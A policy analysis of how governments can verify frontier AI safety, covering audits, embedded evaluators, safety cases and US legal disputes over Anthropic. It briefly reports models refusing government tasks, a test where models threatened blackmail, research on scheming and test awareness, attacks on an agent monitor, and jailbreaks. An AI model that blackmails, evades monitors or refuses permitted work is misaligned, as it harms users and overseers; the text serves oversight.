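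Testers can prove that a model is dangerous by attacking it successfully, but a failed attack is much weaker evidence that it is safe. The worst behaviour they find is only a lower bound on the worst the model could do, as Brundage and colleagues point out. Outside testers seldom have more than a few weeks and often have only days. Most have "black-box" access, which lets them send requests and read the answers, as any customer can. "Grey-box" access also shows some of the model's intermediate reasoning, and "white-box" access includes the weights. Developers sometimes update a model during a test, or switch to a weaker version when their servers are busy, without telling the testers.

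Test results may also not carry over to real use. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to make results informative beyond the settings of the test. Agents make this harder because they take many steps, and a tester who looks only at the outcome can miss a serious mistake along the way. METR (2026) recommended that Anthropic investigate more deeply whether Claude Opus 4.6 can tell when it is being tested.

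Tests can exaggerate danger too. In July 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute criticised many tests of whether models secretly act against people's wishes for relying on anecdotes and lacking control conditions. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* cites an Anthropic experiment in which models threatened to blackmail a user. The researchers had set out to produce blackmail and closed off the models' other options. Such an experiment can show that a model is capable of blackmail, but not how often it would resort to it in ordinary use. Before restricting a release, officials should ask how many attempts the testers made and what the model did in a comparable situation without the pressure.

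### Audits of company practices

An audit covers the model and the records, staff and systems around it. After agreeing on a scope with the company, the auditor inspects documents, interviews staff and repeats some of the company's tests. The company can correct factual errors in the draft, but the auditor decides on the conclusions and records any objections.

Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for such audits. Their cost estimates are very uncertain.

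| Level | Length and rough cost | What auditors can find | What they can still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Dangers that standard tests reveal, and glaring gaps between policies and documents | Hidden systems and any deliberate concealment |
| 2: moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Carelessness, selective use of test results, and gaps between policy and practice | Problems outside the sample, and long-running concealment |
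| 3: high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Most concealment, including large undisclosed training runs | Highly sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring system |
| 4: very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Completely new ways of evading detection |

They recommend level 1 as a minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. In January 2026, they thought that level 2 could be ready by mid-2026 with enough investment and that levels 3 and 4 might be ready during 2027.

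A level-1 audit is of little use to a regulator that doubts a developer's honesty, because the auditors take most of the company's statements at face value. It is more useful to a regulator that doubts the developer's competence. At level 2, auditors also check that the model they examined is the one customers are using, and look at decision records to see whether staff followed the company's release procedure.

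Brundage and colleagues say that auditors should draw an adverse conclusion when a company refuses to show them something without an adequate reason, as financial auditors already do. They also want each finding to lapse when the facts behind it change, for instance when the developer relaxes a safety filter. But there is no agreement yet on how large a change should trigger a new review.

### Evaluators inside the company

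On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei pledged to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic, and OpenAI soon made a similar promise. Anthropic announced on 15 October that six METR employees had started, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. They have desks, company equipment and roughly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can't see customer data or privileged exchanges with lawyers. They usually can't see how the models are designed either, because METR also works with other companies.

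The METR team can follow a decision while staff are still making it, whereas an auditor often has to reconstruct it from documents. METR can also publish its findings. Anthropic can remove information in a few categories fixed in advance, but it has no veto, and METR can say publicly if it considers the cuts excessive.

Other evaluators have weaker rights. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes three tiers, with METR alone at the top. Evaluators in the middle tier receive less information but can publish without approval. Groups in the bottom tier, such as the biosafety nonprofit SecureBio, carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish.

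As recently as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI had been seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people familiar with the talks cited in Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all its discussions, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by evaluators it had not worked with before. OpenAI said it redacted confidential information but did not seek approval over whole reports. The companies do have secrets to protect, but the same detail, such as how a developer trained a model, can be both a trade secret and important evidence of risk.

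A small team can't certify a whole frontier AI company, but it can find serious problems if it chooses where to look. METR (2026) reports that one METR employee and one Redwood employee spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs objects that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab" and that banks get whole teams, with rotating staff.

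A team inside one company also can't show how that company compares with its rivals. METR tried to address this in a February and March 2026 pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave it access to their most capable internal models. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that, except where noted, the companies' redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions. A regulator that can't read the full text would want a statement like that in every published review.

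### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The developer states its main claim, breaks it into smaller claims, gives evidence for each and lists its assumptions. A reviewer then looks for the weakest part of the argument.

Suppose a developer claims that its model will answer no more than one dangerous request in 1,000. It has a filter that blocks 99% of such requests and a separate monitor that catches 90% of the rest:

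0.01 × 0.10 = 0.001, or one in 1,000

The calculation assumes that requests that get past the filter are no harder for the monitor to catch than other requests. If the same disguise fools both, the monitor may catch none of the requests the filter misses, and the model would answer one dangerous request in 100. Separate tests of the filter and the monitor wouldn't reveal this, so the reviewer should ask the developer to test them together, using requests that people have disguised to fool both.

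Anthropic's published risk reports make arguments of this kind. Its February 2026 report assessed the risk that its models could cause a catastrophe by automating AI research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used the model, and METR thought the sample size and question wording made the answers weak evidence. METR's criticism shows which claim needed better evidence, but it doesn't show that the models were dangerous. METR (2026) also published both versions of its review and explained the differences, so readers can see what changed after Anthropic proposed revisions.

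In its separate review of Claude Opus 4.6, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the model's own misaligned actions was "very low but not negligible", although it found several of the supporting claims weak. Officials who read only the conclusion would miss those weaknesses. Reviewers also need evidence that the public can't see. For an earlier review, METR (2025) used internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees.

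The developer writes the safety case, so it can leave out a danger it has not thought of or would prefer not to mention. Officials should compare the safety case with their own list of dangers before they examine its evidence.

### Reports from staff

An employee may know that a manager ended a test early or that a written procedure is never followed. A regulator needs a confidential channel outside the company so that employees can report such problems. Officials ask for dates, systems and documents, then check them against logs or other witnesses without identifying the source, before raising the problem with the company. Even one accurate report can help auditors decide where to look, though it can't show how common the problem is. Employees can also be mistaken or have a grudge, so an unchecked report should only be used to open an inquiry.

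By October 2026 OpenAI had fired three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they were fired for how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak. OpenAI disputed this account and said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors.

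Outsiders can't tell which account is right, but uncertainty alone may discourage staff from speaking to evaluators. A developer could reduce it by naming the people who staff may talk to about safety and promising not to punish staff for those conversations. It could still forbid staff to take files home or share them with a rival.

### Staged release with conditions

Officials can attach conditions to each stage of a release. They would specify who gets the model first, what the developer must record, what result would allow wider access and what would stop it. In *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, Sexton (2026) wants trusted defenders of critical infrastructure to have access first.

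A trouble-free first stage is limited evidence that general release will be safe. If partners use a model 10,000 times without a serious incident, a common rule of thumb puts the upper limit on the true rate at about 3 in 10,000, with 95% confidence. At that rate, 100 million uses after general release could produce 30,000 serious incidents. The calculation also assumes that the public will behave like the partners, but approved hospitals and banks have little reason to use the model for attacks.

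During the early stage, officials can see whether the developer keeps to the list of approved users, reports faults on time and repairs them. If it does, they have a reason to relax the conditions at the next stage.

### Who pays the auditor

AI evaluators get most of their money from philanthropy and from the developers they assess. An auditor that hopes for another contract has a reason to be lenient, even if its fee doesn't depend on the result. Accounting firms have faced this problem for decades, and Brundage and colleagues cite the failures at Enron and Wirecard as warnings.

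Anthropic named Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator and will pay it directly for the work. Anthropic and Accenture have also had a joint business group since December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developers they assess. Faculty may still do honest work, but a critical report could put Accenture's larger commercial relationship with Anthropic at risk.

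Other industries commonly test an auditor's independence by checking whether one client provides more than 10% or 15% of its fees. An auditor whose only clients were six frontier developers paying equal fees would get 16.7% from each, exceeding both limits. Other safeguards are easier to apply, such as those from Brundage and colleagues, who would forbid lead auditors to own shares in the company they assess and require a gap between working for a developer and auditing it.

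They also discuss having insurers, business customers or an industry levy pay for audits, but recommend none of these yet because there is little evidence on how well they work. A levy would help with release decisions because the developer would not need to hire the auditor. If officials chose the auditor instead, they could pick one that shared their view of the company. Drawing the auditor by lot from a long enough approved list would limit that risk, but at the end of 2025 only a few hundred people worldwide worked full-time on this kind of safety assessment.

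A nonprofit that refuses developers' money still needs their permission to evaluate them. As long as evaluation is voluntary, a company can withdraw that permission after a damaging report.

### CAISI's capacity and independence

Officials need enough expertise to question an auditor's work and enough independence to publish unwelcome findings. In the US, such officials would most naturally work at CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, which was renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in autumn 2026.

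Sexton puts the centre's budget at $15 million. In November, AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* put it at $10 million a year, about an eighth of what the centre's British counterpart receives. Either amount is small for the job. Brundage and colleagues estimate that one level-2 audit of each of the six companies that signed the White House Accord would cost at least $6 million, not counting the centre's own model testing. Sexton wants Congress to provide at least $100 million a year.

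The centre also lost two directors in 2026. Collin Burns served for four days in April, his replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of its parent institute has been acting director since. In June, officials including Sean Cairncross told the centre to stop publishing its assessments of models while agencies implemented the new executive order, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. It had not resumed by November.

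Control moved towards the White House in the autumn. The three senior officials due to move there from the centre would answer to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, according to the report that Reuters relayed. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department. AP, citing two anonymous former officials, then reported that staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

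One argument for the move is that officials who decide on releases need test results quickly. Some people also expect the centre to gain influence and perhaps money, according to AP. Critics fear that the White House could alter or suppress the centre's findings. No public evidence shows that anyone has changed a result, but the White House has already stopped the centre from publishing. The public learned what the centre's researchers thought of Fable 5's safeguards only because Anthropic disclosed it.

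The UK's AI Security Institute has a budget of £66 million and more than 100 technical staff. It publishes a relatively large amount about its methods and findings, although Brundage and colleagues call even that limited. In 2025, for example, it criticised weak tests, which gave sceptics of AI risk an argument they were quick to use. Its main advantages over the American centre are its resources and openness. It is not completely free from politics or companies, because it is also a government body and depends on developers to let it test their models before release.

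More money for the American centre would pay for better tests, but the White House could still withhold the results. To prevent that, the centre would need both a director whom officials can't dismiss over an unwelcome finding and a duty to publish at least a summary of each assessment.

### Acting before the rules are complete

Even a well-run agency will face dangers that no rule covers. It can still follow a procedure that tells the developer what is happening and limits the damage if officials are wrong:

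1. Officials publish the factors they will consider, and mark the list as provisional. A short list of minimum conditions, such as knowing who has access to the model, is enough to start with.
2. When a problem arises, they state the concern in writing and attach the evidence. If the evidence is classified, they give as full a summary as they can.
3. The developer answers by a deadline that fits the danger, which could be hours for an attack in progress and weeks for a poor audit.
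4. Officials choose the least restrictive measure that would deal with the danger adequately.
5. They record their reasons, including the developer's answer and the milder measures they rejected.
6. They set a date on which the measure ends unless they renew it.
7. When they have made the same decision several times, they turn it into a rule.

Suppose officials learn of a jailbreak that gets a model to write working attacks on hospital software. They send the developer the prompts at 9 a.m. and ask for an answer by 5 p.m. The developer confirms the flaw, says a permanent repair will take ten days and offers to block all requests about hospital software until then. Officials could ask for closer monitoring, accept the block, limit the model to approved partners or order a full withdrawal. Monitoring alone would let some attacks through. If their testers can't get past the block, it is adequate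 and the two harsher measures are unnecessary, so officials accept it for 14 days.

If testers got past it, officials would have to go further. In an emergency, they could act before hearing from the developer, as long as they held the hearing within a day or two. The hearing would still matter, because the developer knows how a measure will work in practice. If officials had asked Anthropic in June how it would comply with a ban on foreign access, they could have learned that the ban would shut out everyone.

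An expiry date makes officials look at the evidence again. Sexton similarly wants decisions to be time-bound and, as far as possible, reversible. A developer might try to wait out the 14 days without fixing the flaw, so officials should be able to renew a measure on the old evidence if the flaw remains. Officials should need new evidence to renew it once the developer has fixed the flaw.

The last step follows the gradual move from standards to rules that Schuett and colleagues recommend. They assume that regulators can currently judge a company's practices better than they can write detailed requirements, and that developers are best placed to invent new safety methods. A detailed rule written too early might therefore require the wrong method. But supervising companies under standards also takes expertise, which Schuett and colleagues want governments to build urgently. An agency that lacks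 the expertise to write good rules may not have enough to supervise standards well either.

That is a reason for an agency as small as the American centre to adopt a few simple rules early, which Schuett and colleagues' approach allows. If officials have asked three developers for a list of everyone with access to a restricted model, and all three produced it within 24 hours, the officials can make that deadline a rule, though they should first let other developers comment, since three cases may not be typical. A fixed rule is less suitable for deciding how strong a safeguard must be, because the answer changes with the model and with what attackers have learned. There, officials should keep the standard and publish their past decisions as examples.

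## When does discretionary judgement become arbitrary?

Officials who act before the rules are complete have to use their own judgement, and a company that loses will often call the result arbitrary. Six different faults can justify that complaint:

- **No standard known in advance.** The company had no way to find out what officials would require of it.
- **No evidence.** Officials have no facts to support their conclusion, or the facts they have contradict it.
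- **Unequal treatment of like cases.** A rival in the same position fares better, and no relevant difference explains why.
- **An improper motive.** Officials want to punish a critic, help a friend or settle a score.
- **No reasons.** The company learns the result but not the grounds, so it can't correct a mistake or fix the problem.
- **No review.** Nobody independent of the officials can examine the decision and overturn it.

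A decision can have one of these faults without the others. For example, an agency might apply a clear standard to solid evidence but refuse to let anyone check the result. But without reasons or review, the other faults are hard to detect. A company that gets no explanation can't tell whether officials acted on strong evidence, weak evidence or hostility toward it.

### How much discretion officials need

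Kenneth Culp Davis, an American scholar of administrative law, thought no government could work without discretion. In *Discretionary Justice* (1969), he objected only to unnecessary discretion and described three ways to control it. Confining discretion means setting its outer limits, for example with a law that lets officials suspend a model for no more than 14 days. Structuring it means guiding how officials choose within those limits, through published policies, findings, reasons and past decisions. Checking it means having someone else review the choice.

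Davis wanted agencies to write rules earlier than they usually do. An agency that cannot yet cover a whole subject can start by publishing how it would decide one hypothetical case. Officials could announce, for instance, what they would do about a jailbreak that reveals only what free tools already reveal. Davis also worried about decisions that officials make informally, such as whom a police officer arrests or which charge a prosecutor drops. Like those decisions, a telephone call asking a company to withdraw its product leaves little record and involves no hearing.

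Louis Kaplow, a Harvard professor of law and economics, asked when a rule is worth the trouble of writing. In *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), he treats the difference as one of timing. Officials work out the content of a rule before people act and the content of a standard afterwards. A rule therefore costs more to write, but companies spend less on finding out what it means and officials spend less on applying it. These savings recur every time the question comes up. In a simplified form, a rule is cheaper overall if:

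*N* × (*S* − *R*) > *F*

Here *N* is the number of cases that arise before the rule goes out of date, *S* is the cost of settling one case under a standard, *R* is the cost under a rule, and *F* is the extra cost of writing the rule. Suppose a rule on customer lists costs an extra $300,000 to write and saves $50,000 per case. It breaks even at six cases. A rule on the strength of safeguards might cost an extra $3 million and save $200,000 per case, so it would need 15 cases to break even. If new attacks made it obsolete after four, officials would do better with a standard. (All these figures are invented.)

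The US government can fairly use this reasoning to defend having no detailed rule on jailbreaks in June 2026, but not to defend staying silent after a decision. Kaplow notes that a standard can become something like a rule as decisions accumulate, but other developers can learn from those decisions only if officials publish them.

### The faults in American case law

*Yick Wo v. Hopkins* (1886) is the classic case of unequal treatment. San Francisco had made it a crime to run a laundry in a wooden building without the consent of the board of supervisors, and the ordinance gave no criteria for consent. About 310 of the city's 320 laundries were wooden, and Chinese residents owned about 240 of the 320. Yick Wo had run his laundry for 22 years and held certificates from the fire wardens and the health officer. The board refused him and about 200 other Chinese applicants. It refused only one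 applicant who was not Chinese, and let 80 others stay in business under similar conditions.

The Supreme Court ruled unanimously for Yick Wo, although the ordinance did not mention race. Fire safety could not explain the pattern of permit decisions, so Yick Wo did not need a document revealing the supervisors' motives. An AI developer could not easily make the same argument, because with only five or six frontier developers, a clear statistical pattern might take years to emerge.

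In *Hornsby v. Allen* (1964), the main faults were the lack of standards and reasons. A woman who said she met every requirement for a liquor-store licence in Atlanta complained that the mayor and aldermen had refused her without explanation. She alleged that they really decided by consulting her ward's aldermen. A federal appeals court revived her lawsuit, holding that the city needed standards applicants could discover and had to give applicants a hearing. If the trial court found no such standards, it was to stop the city from refusing licences under the existing system until the city adopted some.

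The mayor of Lakewood, Ohio, had to give reasons for refusing a newspaper permission to put vending boxes on the pavement, but he could satisfy the law by saying that a permit was not in the public interest. In *City of Lakewood v. Plain Dealer Publishing Co.* (1988), the Supreme Court ruled 4–3 that the paper could challenge this system before the mayor had refused it a permit. A newspaper that needs a new permit every year may soften its criticism of the mayor. A court looking at a single refusal would also struggle to distinguish censorship from a real concern about crowded pavements.

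A developer that releases a new model every few months has a similar reason to stay on good terms with officials. But the legal rule may not protect the developer, because *Lakewood* concerned permits closely tied to speech, and courts have not settled whether releasing an AI model counts as speech.

Under *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), a US agency's decision is arbitrary if the agency relied on factors Congress did not intend it to consider, ignored an important part of the problem, or gave an explanation that contradicts the evidence. In that case, the road-safety agency had required carmakers to fit airbags or automatic seat belts, then dropped the requirement after learning that most manufacturers planned to use belts that owners could easily detach. The Supreme Court found this arbitrary because the agency had never considered requiring airbags alone.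 The agency could still drop the requirement if it addressed that alternative and explained its choice.

Informal pressure can also break the law. The National Rifle Association (NRA), a gun-rights group, alleged that New York's financial regulator, Maria Vullo, had privately told an insurer she would be lenient about unrelated violations if it stopped doing business with gun groups. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously let the case go ahead. A regulator may criticise a group and enforce the law, but may not threaten enforcement to make other companies punish the group for its views.

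*Vullo* doesn't forbid officials from asking a developer for a delay on safety grounds. The request for a limited preview of GPT-5.6 would raise a problem under this ruling only if officials had made it to punish or suppress speech, and no public evidence suggests that.

### The Pentagon's "supply chain risk" designation

Two courts have reviewed the US government's loss of trust in Anthropic, and they reached opposite results. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest account of the facts. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024, and the Pentagon had given the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic permit "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions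 but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or perhaps use emergency powers to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Dario Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company. Anthropic received formal notices under two statutes on 4 March and challenged them in separate courts.

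In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August on nearly all its claims. The government's whole written rationale was a four-page memo, dated after Trump's and Hegseth's announcements. In it, the government warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude in the middle of a military operation. Anthropic produced undisputed evidence that it could not. Once the Pentagon has installed a version of Claude, the company can't access it, change it or see what users ask it, and the Pentagon tests each new version before using it.

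The government then fell back on the fear that Anthropic might hide a flaw in a future version. As Lin pointed out, any supplier of an opaque AI system could do that, so the only factor unique to Anthropic was "trust". The memo attributed the government's distrust largely to the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

Lin analysed the retaliation claim in two stages. Anthropic first had to show that it had engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. The government then had to prove that it would have done the same without that motive. It argued that Anthropic's refusal to change the contract was enough to explain the response.

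She rejected this argument for several reasons. The restrictions had been in place for two years without causing alarm, and nobody at the Pentagon had mentioned a supply chain risk until the dispute became public. The government also conceded that Anthropic might secretly alter its model even if it accepted the terms, so accepting them would not have removed the supposed danger. On 4 March, a day after the formal designation, the official who wrote the memo emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

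Lin also found that the Pentagon had violated due process by giving Anthropic no notice or chance to respond. At a hearing, Anthropic could have corrected the mistake about its access to Claude. The statute, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, covers the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system. Lin held that open disagreement over a contract did not fit that definition. Hegseth had also declared, as the law requires, that no milder measure would work, but the record contained no sign that anyone had considered one.

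The ruling did not require the Pentagon to buy anything from Anthropic. The company also lost its claim that the president had violated the separation of powers. According to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026), observers expected the government to appeal.

The other case went directly to the US Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit, which in April refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with how the military obtains AI during a conflict.

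On 25 September a US federal court upheld the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk, by two votes to one. The statute, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, covers anyone who could disrupt a system's operation by manipulating it, and the majority held that it does not require bad intent. Judge Gregory Katsas had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions", but he wrote that the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026).

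The majority relied partly on occasions when Claude refused government tasks. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that Anthropic later resolved those problems. The law firm adds that the government had dropped its claim about tampering with an installed model, but the court was satisfied that Anthropic trained Claude and could in theory supply altered updates.

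| Question | California court, 27 August | D.C. Circuit majority, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Does the statute require hostile or covert conduct? | Yes | No |
| Did the Pentagon have enough evidence? | No, it had no specific reason to expect sabotage | Yes, it had "ample support" |
| Did it retaliate against speech? | Yes | No, it acted because Anthropic refused its contract terms |
| Did the lack of prior notice matter? | Yes, it violated due process | No, a chance to respond would not have changed the decision |

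The wording of the two statutes explains the first disagreement and part of the second, but not the disagreement about motive, since both courts were looking at the same officials in the same week. They may have disagreed about motive partly because the government actions before them differed in scope. Lin was also judging the order to every federal agency and the ban on commercial dealings, which the government admitted had no basis in statute. Both are hard to explain as precautions against unreliable software. The D.C. Circuit was judging a designation limited to the Pentagon's own supply chain, for which the government has a stronger case.

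In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement for the pro-Trump America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) accepts that officials can't end judicial review by invoking national security. But he thinks Judge Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a commander faces when a supplier reserves control over lawful military uses. That uncertainty is a good reason to buy from another company, but a weaker reason to call the supplier a security risk, because Anthropic had stated its limits openly and offered to help the Pentagon move to another provider. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson argued similarly in dissent that the law does not treat "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as this kind of risk, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

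The majority's view of the missing hearing is also open to criticism, because the right to respond is worth little if officials can excuse the lack of a hearing by saying they would have decided the same way. But Anthropic had already spent months explaining its position to the Pentagon. If its refusal was the real ground for the designation, a hearing would probably have added very little.

Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the majority had turned a law aimed at hostile foreigners into one that could cover every government contractor, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reported that the government opposed the petition on 18 November, saying that the case raises no legal question of broad significance.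 Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. While the petition was pending, the Pentagon could keep excluding Claude.

### Why export controls are a hard case

Anthropic could bring those challenges because Congress allows courts to review both kinds of designation. But the June directive came under export-control law, which Congress has largely shielded from such review. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (50 U.S.C. § 4821) exempts the government's functions under the Act from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on how federal agencies make decisions. The exemption removes the duty to consult the public on new rules and the right to ask a court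 to strike down a decision as arbitrary and capricious. A company therefore can't bring a *State Farm* claim against an export control, even if officials ignored an obvious alternative.

Congress had understandable reasons for the exemption. Export controls affect foreign policy and often rest on intelligence, and a company that knew a control was coming could ship its goods before it took effect. But the exemption also covers decisions where none of these reasons applies.

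The main exception is that the Commerce Department must offer a company a hearing before imposing a civil fine under the Act. Anthropic could have obtained a hearing by defying the directive, but it would have risked criminal prosecution as well as the fine. The department's regulations also allow internal appeals, which generally go to the under secretary in charge of export controls. In June that was Jeffrey Kessler, whose superior, Howard Lutnick, had signed the directive.

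Constitutional claims remain possible. In *Webster v. Doe* (1988), a case about a dismissed CIA employee, the Supreme Court said that Congress must be very clear if it wants to stop courts from hearing such claims, and Section 4821 doesn't mention them. In the 1990s, the mathematician Daniel Bernstein used the First Amendment to challenge export controls on publishing encryption code, and won in two courts. The appeals court later withdrew its ruling to rehear the case, and the government relaxed the controls before the rehearing.

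A company can also argue that officials exceeded their powers under the Act, but this is difficult. In *Changji Esquel Textile v. Raimondo* (2022), a Chinese textile maker argued that the Act did not allow export restrictions over alleged forced labour. The D.C. Circuit found the company unlikely to win because it would have to show an extreme error, not just a debatable reading of the Act.

### Applying the six faults to the June directive

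The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that the treatment of Fable 5 was arbitrary and in some ways worse than formal licensing. It says the government had no public standard, relied on verbal evidence and offered no way to challenge the decision. Parts of this criticism are stronger than others. Amazon had written up its findings, for example, so officials had more than verbal evidence. The Institute also warns that companies which refuse the government's voluntary tests will probably face retaliation, but Fable 5 is not an example of this, because Anthropic had let the government test it. The table separates what the public record establishes from what people suspect or dispute.

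| Fault | Established | Suspected or disputed |
|---|---|---|
| No standard known in advance | No published rule said how strong safeguards had to be or when a developer had to withdraw a model | Whether officials had privately warned Anthropic about export controls |
| No evidence | Amazon had found a real way past some of Fable 5's safeguards | How dangerous the flaw was, and whether a China-linked group had access to Mythos |
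| Unequal treatment of like cases | Officials restricted Anthropic's models and took no public action against GPT-5.5 | Whether the models were alike in the ways that mattered |
| An improper motive | Some officials resented the company and said so | Whether resentment or politics caused the directive |
| No reasons | The letter named foreign military intelligence users but gave Anthropic no specific flaw to repair | What officials explained by telephone |
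| No review | The directive had no interagency review, and the statute excludes ordinary court review | Whether a constitutional claim would have succeeded |

The government has a serious answer to several of these faults.

Courts accept that in urgent cases a government may sometimes act first and hold the hearing later. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California gives the example of freezing a suspected terrorist group's money before the group can move it. Officials learned of the jailbreak on 11 June, when anyone could use Fable 5, and acted the next day. That is closer to the court's example than the Pentagon's dispute was. The Pentagon planned to keep using Claude for up to six months after calling it a risk, which is hard to reconcile with an emergency.

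Urgency can therefore excuse the lack of a hearing on 12 June, and perhaps the shortness of the letter. It is a poor excuse for not putting the concerns in writing over the next 18 days, when officials had time to do so and met Anthropic's engineers.

If intelligence agencies knew that a Chinese group was using Mythos, officials might have been unable to say so without exposing a source. The public can't rule this out, and it would make the directive look much more reasonable. But the evidence in such cases is rarely all classified. In August the D.C. Circuit ruled on a company that the Pentagon had labelled a Chinese military company. It held that the government must give such a company notice, show it the unclassified evidence and let it reply in writing, unless there is a particular need for speed.

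Amazon had already told Anthropic about the jailbreak, so the government had no secret to protect there. Officials might have been able to state even the suspicion about China in one unclassified sentence, but Anthropic says they never raised it with the company.

Nobody had agreed on how to grade jailbreaks, and the government had never supervised the public release of a model this capable. Kaplow's argument supports officials here, but they could still have published something simpler, such as who would contact a developer about a flaw and what information that person would provide. Other governments have published their powers. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, contrasts the classified threshold in the US executive order with the EU's AI Act, which states publicly when regulators may demand information from developers or evaluate their models. It also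 notes that some of the EU's terms, such as "appropriate access" for outside evaluators, remain undefined.

Two weeks after the directive to Anthropic, officials asked OpenAI to limit the first release of GPT-5.6, which suggests they were not reserving their caution for a company they disliked. This is the best public evidence against the charge of favouritism. It is not conclusive, because the request came after critics had attacked the directive, and only Anthropic received a legal order. Officials may have ordered one company and asked the other only because Fable 5 was already public and GPT-5.6 was not.

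Equal treatment would not make up for the missing standard. If San Francisco had refused every laundry owner, Yick Wo could not have complained of discrimination, but the owners still would not have known how to get the supervisors' consent.

The public record shows that the directive was based on no published standard, gave inadequate reasons and received no independent review. Urgency and novelty excuse some of these failings for the first few days. The evidence for the directive looks weak, although classified material could change that. Unequal treatment and an improper motive are suspected but not established.

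Despite these findings, Anthropic might have lost in court. The arbitrary-and-capricious claim that succeeded in California was not available against an export control. A due process claim would have had to overcome the government's plea of urgency, which was stronger in June than in March. To support a retaliation claim, the company could have cited the official who wanted an "attitude fix" and Lin's later findings about the Pentagon. But the remark was anonymous, and the directive came from a different department. The government could also have cited Amazon's warning as a reason to act that was unrelated to Anthropic's opinions. It had no comparable event to cite in the Pentagon case.

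Internal messages could do more to establish the motive than further legal argument. If they showed, for instance, that officials asked on 12 June whether GPT-5.5 could find the same vulnerabilities and had a technical reason for treating Fable 5 differently, that would be strong evidence against retaliation. If they showed that officials knew about GPT-5.5 and discussed only Anthropic's politics, suspicion of retaliation would be much harder to dismiss.

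## What rules would keep a judgement of trust accountable?

In June, officials acted under export-control law, which contains no test written for AI models and leaves a company little chance of court review. Legislators in the EU, several US states and Congress have passed or proposed laws designed for frontier AI. Some would let officials stop a model, while others only let them punish a developer that breaks the rules.

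| Law | Who decides | Test | Evidence | Speed | Duration | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | European Commission | Whether the developer has met its duties, or whether a restriction is "necessary and appropriate" | Documents it demands and its own tests of the model | The developer normally gets at least 10 working days to reply | No fixed limit | EU courts |
| California's SB 53 | A court, if the attorney general sues | Whether the developer obeyed the law and its own safety framework | Published frameworks, incident reports, whistleblowers | Developers report serious incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | Fines only | Higher state courts |
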